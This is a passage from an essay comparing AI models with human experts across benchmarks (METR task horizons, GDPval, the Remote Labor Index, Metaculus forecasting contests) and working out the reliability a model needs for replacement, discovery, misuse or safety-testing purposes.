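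Suppose people succeed on half of 90-minute tasks, and their success rate falls half as steeply as the model's each time task length doubles. These assumptions are close to the human results in METR's first study.

| Model's 50% horizon | Longest tasks on which it is as reliable as people |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 3 hours | 6 hours |

Each doubling of the 50% horizon multiplies the new measure by four. This is how the new measure could double every 1.9 months while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The essay forecasts that models will reach human reliability at long task lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

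But a model can match the people in a study without matching the same people at work. In the last row of the example, the model and the people both succeed on only 27% of six-hour tasks. METR gives the human success rates little weight because its participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. An employee who would lose a client by giving up would presumably succeed more often.

On work that requires judgment, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, but the models are improving. Newsroom America reports that METR calls newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

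Those two findings are compatible, because a design can be sound but not worth pursuing. Researchers discard many of their own ideas too. To judge how far the models are from experts, we would need to know how many designs by METR's own staff would pass the same test with the authors' names removed.

Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Todd describes a separate benchmark, LMCA, that compares models' scores with experts' scores on more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match experts in the first half of 2028.

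Matching the experts here means only agreeing with their scores, because those scores are the standard. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Judges who are not experts, on the other hand, can overrate a model. In a 2026 *New York Times* quiz that Todd cites, readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by writers such as Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. The quiz shows that AI can please newspaper readers with a short passage, but that is only part of what makes a novelist an expert.

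### Professional work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers far more occupations, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, graders rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert in just under half of cases. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the expert in about 71% of cases.

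A rate of wins and ties doesn't show how bad the losses are. Suppose a model's work is slightly better than an accountant's on 71% of tasks and contains a ruinous error on the other 29%. It would score the same as a model that is slightly better on 71% of tasks and only slightly worse on the rest. GDPval also gave models all the files and instructions at the start, so it did not test whether they could work out what a client wanted.

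The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture and game development. An agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

Two tests of paid work, one month apart, gave results of nearly 50% (GDPval) and 2.5% (the Remote Labor Index). Part of the gap comes from differences in the models tested and the kinds of work. Another part comes from project length. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer and had more components that could go wrong, and one missing file or broken animation could make the whole result unacceptable. GDPval is therefore closer to a test of the quality of a typical piece of work, while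 the Remote Labor Index is closer to a test of the weakest part of a large project.

Both sets of results predate the current generation of models, and scores on harder tests have since risen quickly. According to Todd, GPT-5.4 could not complete any tasks in March 2026 on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal work. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. A law firm could take this as a sign that models are improving, but it could not yet leave such work to the model.

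### Forecasters, and three answers from one contest

Forecasting contests are unusual in that nobody knows the answers when they start, so neither a person nor a model can have memorised them. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI bots with professional forecasters who have strong records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score for a team of bots against a team of professionals. A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won.

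| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | no |

The summer result is close to a tie, but failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals to a lead of about 6 points for the bots. This rules out a gap as large as those of early 2025, but not a smaller one that would still matter to a serious forecaster.

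Whether a bot matched human experts in this contest depends on which experts it is compared with. The near-tie was between teams of ten. In the individual ranking, professionals took the top four places, so no bot matched the best experts. But the best bot came fifth, ahead of six of the ten professionals, which makes it better than the typical one.

The ranking probably overstates that bot's skill, because the highest scorer among Metaculus's 274 bots is likely to have been lucky as well as good. A buyer who had to choose a bot before the season started might have done worse. Combining all 274 bots didn't help either. That team scored −12.1, and a team does better than its members only if the weak ones don't lower its score too much.

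Other forecasting results are similar. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were probably statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on its benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). On August 20, a bot led the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

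### Which abilities each comparison tests

None of these comparisons covers all four abilities:

| Comparison | Reliability | Speed | Breadth | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-axis index | average scores only | no | wide, but mostly exam-like | little |
| METR's coding and optimisation tasks | success rate over repeated attempts | time limits at most | narrow | some |
| METR's evaluation designs | no | no | narrow | yes |
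| GDPval | average quality, one piece of work per task | no | 44 occupations | little |
| Remote Labor Index | whether a client would accept the whole project | no | many kinds of freelance work | some |
| Metaculus | accuracy and calibration over many questions | no | wide range of subjects | little |

Almost none of the tests measure speed, although that is where models are furthest ahead of experts. A test that scores only quality therefore understates how useful a model is to someone who needs an answer in five minutes. Novelty gets the least attention because it is the hardest to score. Even if a model matched experts on every row of the table, we wouldn't know whether it could invent a new method in their field.

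Results from one row are also weak evidence about the others. A model can match people on clean, well-specified tasks but fall far behind them on office work with incomplete instructions. This may partly explain the gap Naam found between METR's trend and research work at OpenAI and Google.

### The use decides the threshold

Someone who wants to replace an expert needs high reliability, and the required level depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a success is worth g and a failure costs l. With success rate p, using the model without checking its work pays off on average if:

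p > l / (g + l)

If sorting a customer's email correctly saves $5 and sorting it wrongly costs $5, a model breaks even at 50% accuracy. If filling a prescription correctly is worth $5 and a mistake costs $5,000, the break-even accuracy rises to 99.9%.

Replacing someone who already does the job is harder than doing work that would otherwise go undone, because the model has to improve on that person. Suppose a pharmacist makes a mistake on 0.1% of prescriptions and costs $5 per prescription, while a model makes a mistake on 0.3% and costs almost nothing. If each mistake costs $5,000, the model's extra mistakes cost an average of $10 per prescription, twice what the employer saves. By this standard the model doesn't match the pharmacist, even though it is right 99.7% of the time and much faster.

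The required success rate can be far lower when a model is searching for something new. If one attempt costs $1,000, including the time to check it, and a discovery would be worth $10 million, the search pays off when more than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A model with a success rate that low could be an excellent way to find catalysts, even though a chemist who was wrong as often would lose their job. This works only if a verifier can recognise a success and failures are harmless. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture met both conditions. It showed that an AI system could do something no expert had done, but not that it could replace a mathematician for a year.

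Someone misusing a model may also need to succeed only once. If each attempt at a cyberattack has a 0.1% chance of working, 3,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance that at least one works. When a developer decides whether a model is safe to release, how the model compares with an expert hacker on average may matter less than whether an amateur using it can eventually succeed.

Reliability still matters to an attacker when failures attract attention. Suppose each attempt also carries a 1% chance that defenders notice and stop the attacker for good. The chance of ever succeeding then falls to about 9%, because detection is ten times as likely as success on each attempt. A model that is dangerous against an unmonitored system may therefore be much less dangerous against one with good alarms.

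These uses also need different amounts of testing. A company would need about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. A benchmark with 200 tasks is too small to show this, even if the model gets a perfect score.

Safety testers, by contrast, want to show that a model can't do something. A hundred failed attempts rule out a success rate above about 3%, but the rate could still be 1%, and an attacker with 500 attempts would then almost certainly succeed at least once. If the model instead finds a working attack in 30 of the 100 attempts, the testers have shown that it is dangerous, though a 30% success rate would be too low for a company to replace its security engineer with the model.
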